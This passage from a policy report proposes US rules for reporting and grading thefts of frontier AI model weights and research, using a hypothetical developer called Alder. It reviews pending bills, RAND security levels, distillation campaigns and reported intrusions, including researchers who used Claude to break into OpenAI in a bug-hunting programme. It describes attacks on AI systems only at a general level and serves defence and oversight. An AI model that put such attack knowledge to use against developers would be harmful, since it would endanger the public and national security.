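The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could coordinate an emergency effort to limit the damage, then demand access to the model, documents and test results to find out what went wrong. Finally, it could require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

This scheme is attractive because the company commits to a test before it has an incident to explain away. In 2023, OpenAI's executives could wait until they knew the facts to choose their reasons for staying silent. Under Ortega's rules, they would have had to apply a test they had already written.

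Ortega designed the scheme for publicly released models, and although theft is not its main subject, it could cover some thefts. If Alder's case for a released model relies on safeguards that block hacking requests, a thief who copies the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, so the claim no longer holds. But Alder would not have written such a case for an unreleased model, and the theft of a training method might not weaken any claim about the models already on sale. Ortega allows that companies could in principle write these cases for internal models too. The definition could also cover too many events, because it sets no minimum and a great many small events weaken a claim slightly.

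Ortega doesn't say which agency would do all this. The choice matters because each candidate would approach a theft based on the work it already does. The Commerce Department focuses on exports, and CISA focuses on outages. The FBI wants an arrest, and the NSA may want to watch the thief for a while or learn the stolen technique for its own use.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan chose Commerce in the July FRONTIER Act. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive and review the incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", under conditions that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

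- A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
- Each order states its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted.
- The developer can get a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
- Congress receives every order.

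These conditions would meet most of the objections to the June order against Anthropic, which nobody outside the Commerce Department had to review. But they may not have applied to that order, because they cover orders based on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by mass casualties or more than $1 billion of property damage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited the risk of foreign military intelligence getting the models, and could presumably do so again under export law. An order to a developer also has no effect on a copy that has already been stolen.

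The other leading proposals focus on who tests models and who can block their release. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers but does not define an incident.

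Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants evaluators inside the labs. His outline for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The outline is mainly about the pace of development, so the copying of a finished model by a spy is a side issue.

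Testing rules would nonetheless help whoever has to judge a theft. An official who already has Alder's test results does not have to spend the first week finding out what the stolen model can do. The SAFE AI Act would be more useful here than MONITOR because its evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally, and a thief may well prefer a model that is not for sale. Evaluators who work in the building might also hear of a theft before the company's lawyers decide whether to report it. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

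None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its session ends in January will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that they are keen on new security rules, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing law. The Republicans have a point, because CISA is more than a year late with the CIRCIA rule.

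### Several agencies, or outsiders with clearances

A board of agencies would pool what each agency knows and would be less likely to mistake one department's interest for the country's. The strongest argument against a board is delay, and a close second is that no one in particular is to blame for its mistakes. Intelligence agencies also tend to dominate discussions when they hold most of the secrets, as critics of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process have found.

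Delay matters less if the board only makes the formal determination, while the FBI and the company respond without waiting for it. Because there are so few frontier developers, the board could also stay on call and meet as needed instead of monthly.

Outsiders could criticise the government, which agencies find hard to do. Warner's bill shows how Congress might give them access to secrets. Its Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would combine members chosen by NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury with technical experts from outside government. The Commerce Secretary would sponsor all of them for Top Secret clearances, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to ensure they saw relevant threat information. Members would disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that could benefit them or their employers.

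As drafted, that board would work out which capabilities make a model a serious risk and recommend security practices, but it would not judge incidents. Companies could separately and voluntarily report incidents to NIST in confidence. Still, a body with those members and clearances could assess a theft with much better information than an ordinary auditor.

Some of the outside experts would work for AI developers, and Warner probably couldn't avoid this. Most people who know what a new training method is worth work for the company that invented it or a rival. If Alder's board hearing included an engineer from a competitor, Alder would be reluctant to describe what it had lost. Recusal solves the problem in an individual case, but with five or six developers, it may leave few experts to hear the case.

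A board's independence also depends on who can dismiss its members. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which mixed officials with private experts, published a severe report in 2024 on security failures at Microsoft that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a proposal for a new board that would also cover AI. Fixed terms and a rule against removal without cause would make its members harder to dismiss than the old board's.

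The July FRONTIER Act takes another route to independence by requiring each of the largest developers to retain a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety measures continuously. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that such a small industry needs a new market of private assessors, and suggests that the government could do the work faster and more independently. Schiff, who supports private verifiers in his own bill, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* in September that monitors inside companies must be "truly independent". A verifier with perhaps five possible clients will find it difficult to be independent of them.

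### A rule that leaves little to judge

Congress could list events that a company must report whatever the company thinks of them, so the decision to notify may not need a better judge. The July FRONTIER Act does this for models. Its first kind of "critical safety incident" is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or copying, even if nobody is hurt. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

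This corrects the main fault in California's definition, which leaves out the theft of weights unless it results in death or injury. It also fits the last row of the notification model, because the penalty does not depend on whether the theft proves serious. The trade publication PYMNTS noted in June that Representative Nathaniel Moran wanted to put incident reporting into a separate bill because he believed it would attract support from both parties and move faster. He was probably right about the politics, since few people will defend a company's right to conceal the theft of a dangerous model from the FBI.

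A list covers only the incidents its drafters thought of. The July text does not mention algorithmic insights, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about the 2023 breach under this bill too. The Discord users who got into Mythos Preview used the model but, as far as is known, never touched its weights, and a lawyer could argue that using the model was not access to the weights. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is injured, which would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's definitions do not specify when control is lost. "Unauthorised access" to weights might include an engineer opening the wrong folder, so the list could also be too broad.

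The reports would also reach more people than a victim might like, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Dozens of state offices, some with modest security defences, might then hold an account of how someone copied a frontier model.

Even a perfect list would determine only which incidents must be reported, and somebody would still have to decide whether a theft was a national security matter. On the evidence of these cases, a board of agencies is the best candidate, provided that it hears from the company and that one named official can act while it deliberates. Outsiders with clearances are better placed to review the board's decisions afterwards than to make them. The company should supply most of the facts but have the least say in the decision, because it has the most at stake.

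### Whether the rules would protect large companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies welcome rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. This charge deserves an answer, since the companies asking for regulation already have the lawyers, evaluators and security staff it would require.

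The July FRONTIER Act tries to meet the objection by sorting developers into tiers. Every developer that trains a model above a computing threshold must report incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development also need annual audits. Private verifiers are compulsory only for those with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending above $10 billion. If notification cost $5 million, as it did for Alder, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer at the bottom of the highest tier and 10 percent for one at the bottom of the middle tier, and the burden would be greater for a young company with no revenue.

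The objection is strong against licensing and weaker against a duty to report theft. Licensing requires every developer to spend money and time before each release. A duty to report theft requires nothing until a theft happens, and the first notice can then be a page long. Developers that publish their weights would rarely need to report that someone had copied them. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because a foreign intelligence service looking for a new training method would have good reason to target the start-up that invented it, which may have only two people working on security.

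### Civil liberties

A developer's report on an incident may contain information about people who did nothing wrong. A report on covert distillation might include the names, payment details and questions of customers who had only bought a cheap subscription from a reseller involved in it. CIRCIA limits what agencies may do with the reports they receive. Without a similar limit, a duty to report attacks on AI models could let intelligence agencies see what ordinary Americans ask those models.

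Warner's bill would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. That would prepare the agency to judge a later theft, but it would also give a spy agency early use of every powerful model and might create another place from which to steal one.

Employees have reason to worry too. The bill would have its board develop ways for companies to measure the risk posed by staff with access to their models. That provision doesn't mention nationality, but after the failed prosecutions of researchers such as Anming Hu, an engineer born in China could fairly ask what companies would measure.

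Government classification would also affect people who disclose incidents. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach, and of its agents' activities on a German wiki, from journalists and not from the company. The two people who told The New York Times about the breach risked their jobs, and could have risked prison if a government board had classified it.

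## Criteria for the theft of AI models and research

None of the tests in the eight cases is suited to judging the theft of an AI model, so the criteria below are this reference's own proposal. First, a company that learns of certain plain facts must notify the government within a fixed time, whether or not it thinks the theft matters. A board of agencies then grades the theft, explains the grade in writing and revises it as evidence comes in.

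Many of the criteria adapt ideas from two RAND reports on how developers can protect themselves. RAND (2024) used interviews with 32 experts to work out what it takes to keep model weights safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the method to algorithmic insights.

### Facts that a company must report

A developer would have 72 hours to notify a single federal office once it reasonably believed that one of these things had happened:

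- A person or an AI agent copied any part of an unpublished frontier model's weights without permission.
- Someone changed such a model's weights, training data or training code without permission.
- An outsider used a model that the developer had not released, or had restricted to chosen partners.
- Someone took material from a list of restricted research that the developer drew up in advance.
- Accounts with false identities sent a model more than 100,000 requests in one copying campaign.

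The deadline would shorten to 24 hours if the intruder might still have access. Here, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law.

An engineer can establish most of these facts from logs. None of them depends on who the thief was or how much the country lost, so a company could not justify its silence on the grounds that the hacker was a private person, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023. The 72-hour deadline matches those in CIRCIA and the July FRONTIER Act.

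To write the list of restricted research, a developer must decide what is valuable before a theft gives it a reason to understate the loss. A careful developer needs such a list anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include formal sensitivity labels among the measures for stopping insiders and criminal gangs.

The figure of 100,000 requests is a judgment call. It would cover all three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, the smallest of which involved just over 150,000 exchanges, but leave out most individual customers who break the rules.

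### How the board would grade a stolen model

The board scores the theft from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria. The lowest score is the starting grade.

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief took | Nothing usable | Part of the weights, a large set of answers, or temporary use | Enough to run a weaker version | A complete working copy |
| What the model can do | Tests found no dangerous abilities | Some help to experts | Serious help to people with some training | Serious harm without training, or feats beyond any expert |
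| When an equal model will be openly available | It already is | Within three months | In three to seven months | In seven months or more |
| Whether the thief can use it | No means and no likely buyer | Would need to find computers or skills | Unknown thief | Has the computers and skills |

The lowest score sets the grade because a stolen model is dangerous only if the copy works, the model can do harm, the thief could not have downloaded an equally good one, and the thief can run it or sell it. If one condition fails, high scores on the others should not make up for it. CISA adds its scores, so a two-day outage at the invented AI developer Alder could outrank the permanent loss of Alder's best model.

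The board then adjusts the starting grade, within the limits of 0 and 3:

- It adds one if the thief still has access that an ordinary customer could not buy.
- It adds one if the evidence shows that a foreign state carried out or ordered the theft.
- It subtracts one if somebody has reversed the loss.

| Grade | Name | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company matter | Leave it to the company and, if it wishes, the police |
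| 1 | Watch | Warn other developers and look again when the facts change |
| 2 | National security matter | Give the case priority at the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and tell the relevant committees of Congress |
| 3 | Emergency | Coordinate the response from the White House |

A grade of 2 or 3 is a formal determination that the theft is a national security matter. It directs officials' attention but gives them no new power over the developer. An order to withdraw a model or classify research would still need its own legal basis.

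The board would set a provisional grade within three business days and a final one, with reasons, within 30 days. It would review the grade after six months and then every year, as the agencies in the VEP do with flaws they keep secret. The developer would see all but the classified reasons and could reply in writing. Outsiders with security clearances would review the decisions afterwards, and the government would publish how many thefts received each grade.

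### What was taken, and what it can do

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, according to RAND, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a document. A developer with good logs can often tell whether the thief got everything. If the logs are unclear, the board should assume the thief took every file they could reach, because otherwise a company could lower its grade by keeping poor records. An encrypted copy would score 0 as long as the thief had no key.

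An incomplete set of weights scores 1 rather than 0 because a thief can still learn from it, even if it does not run. RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture, the structure its designers chose before training, from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to develop the model.

To judge what the model can do, the board would start from the developer's own risk ratings. Several companies have published policies that match a model's dangers to the safeguards it needs, and RAND designed its security levels to fit those policies. The ratings are useful because they exist before the theft, but a company may understate its own model's risks. Government tests provide a check, but they also have limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security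 Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, which left the public with only OpenAI's word that they worked.

That gap matters less after a theft. A thief with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, so the board needs to know what the model can do without them. It should use the higher of the developer's and the government's ratings, and give an untested model a 3 until someone tests it.

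Testing models before an incident would save days when officials have to grade one. Britain's institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview the week before Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorised access to the model, the Miami Herald reported. An official asked to grade that incident could have read the results the same day.

### Whether others have it, and whether the thief can use it

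A thief gains nothing by stealing a model that anybody can download. RAND likewise says there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. It also lists the availability of comparable capabilities among the factors a developer should consider when deciding how much security a model needs.

The bands in the table are based on recent measurements. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap keeps shrinking, the bands will need to shrink too.

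The board should compare open models with the stolen model on the abilities that make it dangerous, because an open model can match a closed one on some abilities but not others. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to a Claude model only 4.3 months older. In a long exercise that required chaining those skills into a complete attack, it got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which another open model, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. If Alder's stolen model is dangerous because it finds new flaws, an open model that is good at structured exercises is not a substitute for it.

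If the stolen weights are complete, a thief's limited resources rarely lower the grade. The thief needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which is far less than it took to train. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but it estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A criminal gang could rent the computers. An unknown thief scores 2 because even a thief with no use for the model could sell it.

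### Continuing access, alteration and reversal

Continuing access raises an incident's grade because an intruder who is still inside can finish an incomplete copy. Access that anyone can buy does not count, because counting it would raise the grade of every campaign to copy a model through its public service.

Sabotage needs its own rule because a saboteur may take nothing, in which case the incident would score 0 on the first criterion. If someone has altered a model that government agencies or infrastructure companies use, the case should start at grade 2 and stay there until the developer shows that the change was harmless or restores a clean version. To do either, the developer needs a trusted version for comparison. RAND recommends frequent checks of this kind on the systems that hold the weights.

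The theft of a model is rarely reversible. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The FBI might seize the thief's only copy before anybody else gets it, but proving that a digital file has no other copies is hard. The board should subtract a grade only if investigators have evidence that no other copies exist, such as records showing that the thief's computer never sent the file anywhere.

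### Why the thief's identity should not decide whether to notify

If a company had to identify the thief before reporting a theft to the government, thefts would often go unreported, because the company may lack the evidence, as OpenAI did in 2023. The first thief's identity is also a poor guide to where a copy will end up. A student who steals a model to impress his friends can post it online, where any foreign laboratory can download it.

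The counterargument is that the thief's identity determines whether a theft is a matter for the state. If an employee takes files to start a company, the police and the civil courts can deal with it. A duty to report every such case would bring federal agents into ordinary employment disputes, and experience suggests that employees born in China would be suspected more than others.

This objection is weak when someone has copied the weights of a frontier model, because that should be rare and is serious whoever does it. It is stronger for research, because researchers often change jobs and take what they know with them. The duty to notify therefore covers listed material that someone took, not knowledge in a departing employee's head. A notice should also describe what happened without guessing at anyone's loyalties.

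Attribution to a foreign state should still raise the grade, because a foreign intelligence service can deliver a stolen model to its country's army, wait years to use it, and combine it with material from other thefts. This rule could tempt officials to blame a foreign state in every case, or reward states that hire criminals to steal for them. To limit the first problem, the board should state how confident it is and what kind of evidence it has, and should never treat a suspect's nationality as evidence of state direction. The second problem is real but modest, because a theft by an unknown thief can already reach grade 2.

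### RAND's security levels and the Financial Times report

Officials who don't know who stole a model may be tempted to infer who did from how well its owner guarded it. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the size of operation they can mount, and defines five security levels, each of which should stop the attackers in the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Roughly what they can put into one operation |
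|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
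| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year. There are only about five frontier developers, so such a country could target each one many times.

Developers must do much more at higher levels. At level 2, they keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. At level 3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

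On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

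Anthropic's objection is fair, since outsiders can easily miss defences that nobody discusses. But the company conceded the main point in an August risk report, where it called its security insufficient for its more capable models and put sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, yet met the standard needed.

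Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that stronger security would require the companies to isolate systems, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more anyway.

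Level 3 stops nearly everyone except states, so a successful thief was probably a state, provided the company fully meets the level. Suppose that each year Alder faces three serious attempts by foreign states, 30 percent of which succeed, and 100 attempts by criminals and insiders.

| | Alder fully meets level 3 | Alder falls just short |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a criminal or insider succeeds | 0.5% | 3% |
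| Expected thefts a year by criminals and insiders | 0.5 | 3 |
| Expected thefts a year by states | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that an unexplained theft was a state's work | 64% | 23% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a small shortfall in security can reverse the presumption, because a break-in reveals less about who did it when a company's defences are weaker. The Financial Times' sources placed the two companies in this range, "at or just below" level 3.

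An incident in September shows why it is risky to presume that a state is behind an attack. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, and AI tools may now let three people do what used to take many more.

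The board should therefore presume that a state could have taken the model, or could buy it, but not that one did. A score of 2 for an unknown thief reflects that presumption. The board should add the extra grade for a foreign state only when it has evidence about the particular theft.

### Stolen research

A stolen training method needs different criteria, because the thief still has to build something with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described the properties that make an insight valuable to a thief, though they did not try to measure the damage from particular thefts. Three of these properties can serve as criteria. Each is again scored from 0 to 3, and the lowest of the three scores is the starting grade.

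| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head start it gives | Under 3 months | 3 to 9 months | 9 to 18 months | Over 18 months |
| The form the thief has it in | A hint that something works | A rough description | Notes that an expert could follow | Working code |
| Whether the recipient can use it | No means and no likely buyer | Lacks computers, data or engineers | Unknown recipient | Has all three |

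The adjustments are the same as for models. If the recipient is a domestic rival with no foreign connection, the board would normally settle on 0 and leave the company to sue.

The recipient's computing power matters more for stolen research than for stolen weights, since training a frontier model takes far more of it than running one. Methods for improving a finished model are an exception. They often need so little computing power that a small team can apply them to a model it has downloaded, so a lack of computers should not lower the score much. A method that works only on one company's own chips may be useless to everyone else.

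To estimate the head start, the board can begin with the figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for 2012 to 2023, a halving of the computing needed about every eight months. The value of an insight in months is then

halving time × log₂(saving).

At this pace of one halving every eight months, a stolen method that cuts the computing needed to a quarter would let a thief train today as efficiently as ordinary progress would allow in about 16 months. A twofold saving equals eight months of progress, and a tenfold saving about 27.

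The result is less exact than it looks. The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which put the halving time at 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) quotes the 95 percent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a 2024 study, for an improvement of two to six times a year.

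Two newer estimates use other methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a rate of about 3.5 times a year from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. This rate also includes improvements made after the main training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds up the effects of individual innovations and estimates a rate of about 2.1 times a year.

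| Estimate | Pace | Value of a fourfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Halving every 8 months | 16 months |
| The 2024 study, with its interval | Halving every 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 17 months (9 to 29) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times a year | 9 to 24 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times a year | 13 months |
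| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times a year | 22 months |

The pace of efficiency gains may also have changed since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of model capabilities. They don't cover efficiency, but if efficiency is also improving faster, a fourfold saving is now worth less than 16 months of progress.

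The value of a stolen method also depends on how much computing power the thief has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. A method that saves Alder three quarters of its computing might save a smaller laboratory much less.

The sum also assumes that computing power stays the same, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at about five times a year. A developer that could keep up with that growth and with ordinary progress in methods would gain a factor of four in about six months without stealing anything. The full 16 months apply only to a thief who can't get more chips, so export controls on chips make stolen research more valuable to the countries they target.

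Some insights can't be valued by how much they save, because a new method may give models an ability that no amount of spending could have produced before. The board would have to judge such a method by the ability it creates.

Finally, other people may discover the method independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time for which an insight keeps its special value its shelf life. The head start cannot last longer than the shelf life, so the board should use whichever is shorter. If a fourfold saving gives a 16-month head start, but the thief would have read about the method in a journal five months later anyway, the head start is five months.

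### Four thefts at Alder

The board can apply these criteria to four incidents at Alder. In the most serious, an unknown intruder copies the complete weights of Alder's best unreleased model over a weekend. Tests show that people without training could use the model to attack power grids. Alder had planned to release it in three months, and an equally capable open model would probably follow four to seven months after that.

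In a milder case, an alarm stops an intruder from copying more than 30 of the same model's 120 weight files, but the intruder keeps control of an account on another of Alder's servers for four days.

In the distillation campaign, a foreign AI company uses 1,300 accounts with false names to send nine million requests to a model that Alder has been selling to the public for a month. The requests are about writing software and finding flaws.

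| | Full copy | Partial copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief took | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| What the model can do | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| When an open equal will exist | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Whether the thief can use it | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Starting grade** | **2** | **1** | **1** |
| Adjustment | None at first | Add 1 while the intruder has access | None |
| **Grade** | **2** | **2, then 1** | **1** |

The theft of the full copy is a national security matter from the first day, even though nobody knows who took it. If the FBI later traces the theft to a foreign intelligence service, the grade rises to 3. The theft of the partial copy is a national security matter only while the intruder might still fetch the rest.

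The distillation campaign stays at "watch" unless evidence shows that a government ordered it, which would raise it to 2. Some people would call that too lenient. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argues that national security is a better reason than unfair competition to act against distillation, because Chinese developers tend to publish their weights and could put dangerous skills in anyone's hands. That is a good reason to measure which skills the copier obtained. If tests show that the copier's next model has acquired Alder's most dangerous skills, the board can raise the first score to 2, which also raises the grade.

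In the remaining case, a researcher leaves Alder for a foreign laboratory with 11 pages of notes on a new way to choose training data. The method is on Alder's restricted list and cuts the computing needed by three quarters. The board's experts expect others to find it in about seven months, so the head start scores 1. The notes score 2, and the laboratory scores 3 because it is well equipped. The starting grade is 1, or 2 if a foreign government recruited the researcher.

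The uncertainty about the pace of progress makes no difference here, because even the low estimate of nine months is longer than the shelf life. It would matter if the researcher had taken working code, which scores 3, and nobody else were likely to find the method for two years. The head start could then be anywhere from 9 to 24 months, which spans grades 2 and 3. The board should publish that range in its reasons instead of choosing the figure that suits it.

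### False alarms

The duty to notify would produce some reports that turn out not to matter. If five developers each sent ten notices a year, the total would be fifty, whereas CISA expects more than fifty reports a day under CIRCIA. The rules also exclude some common false alarms. A company need not report an engineer who opens the wrong folder, because the engineer has not copied anything. Nor must it report testers it invited, such as Hacktron's, unless they keep weights or listed research.

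The grades could also lead to false alarms. The Discord users who got into Mythos Preview had temporary use of a very capable model, which gives a starting grade of 1. Their continuing access would have raised it to 2. For up to two weeks, officials would have treated a group of hobbyists as a national security matter. That seems acceptable, because nobody in government could have known at first that they were hobbyists, and the grade would have dropped once Anthropic ended their access.

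A false alarm about a person is worse than one about a file, because an employee named in a notice may lose a clearance or a job before the board has graded the incident. If the board finds no wrongdoing, it should tell the company promptly, and the agencies should correct their records.

### Thefts the criteria would miss

A duty to notify doesn't help if the company never notices the theft. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the operations they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Skilled thieves will therefore be underrepresented in the thefts that companies report. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft from its own sources should be able to ask the board to grade it, and should normally warn the company.

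The criteria would also miss some stolen research. An employee can memorise a compact method, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Experts at their workshop said even a breakthrough could leak in a conversation at a party. A start-up that has never trained a model above the computing threshold might have no duty to report. Congress could extend the duty to any company whose restricted research a larger developer has licensed, though that would leave out start-ups working alone.

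A thief could take a model gradually, in pieces that would each score 1. The board should add up thefts from the same developer over at least a year unless there is good evidence that different people committed them.

### How people might game the grades

A developer could give its models low risk ratings so that any future theft would receive a low grade. It may also have a reason to do this regardless of theft, because its own policy may require more expensive safeguards for dangerous models. Using the higher of the developer's rating and the government's would reduce this problem, but only if the government has tested the model. Untested models automatically receive a 3, which gives the developer a reason to let the government test them.

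A developer could also keep its list of restricted research very short to avoid reporting thefts. One remedy is to treat research as listed if the company keeps it from most of its staff or later calls it a trade secret in court. A company that sues a former employee over a file could not then claim that the file was too unimportant to report.

Other developers might report too much, hoping for tighter controls on foreign rivals. The board should therefore grade distillation cases on evidence it can check, such as payment records and tests of the rival's model, and let the accused company respond before publishing a finding.

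Officials might inflate a grade to justify action against a developer they dislike, or lower one to hide their own failure to prevent a theft. Written scores make both harder, because an official would have to defend a false score on a named criterion, and reviewers could compare it with the logs and test results.
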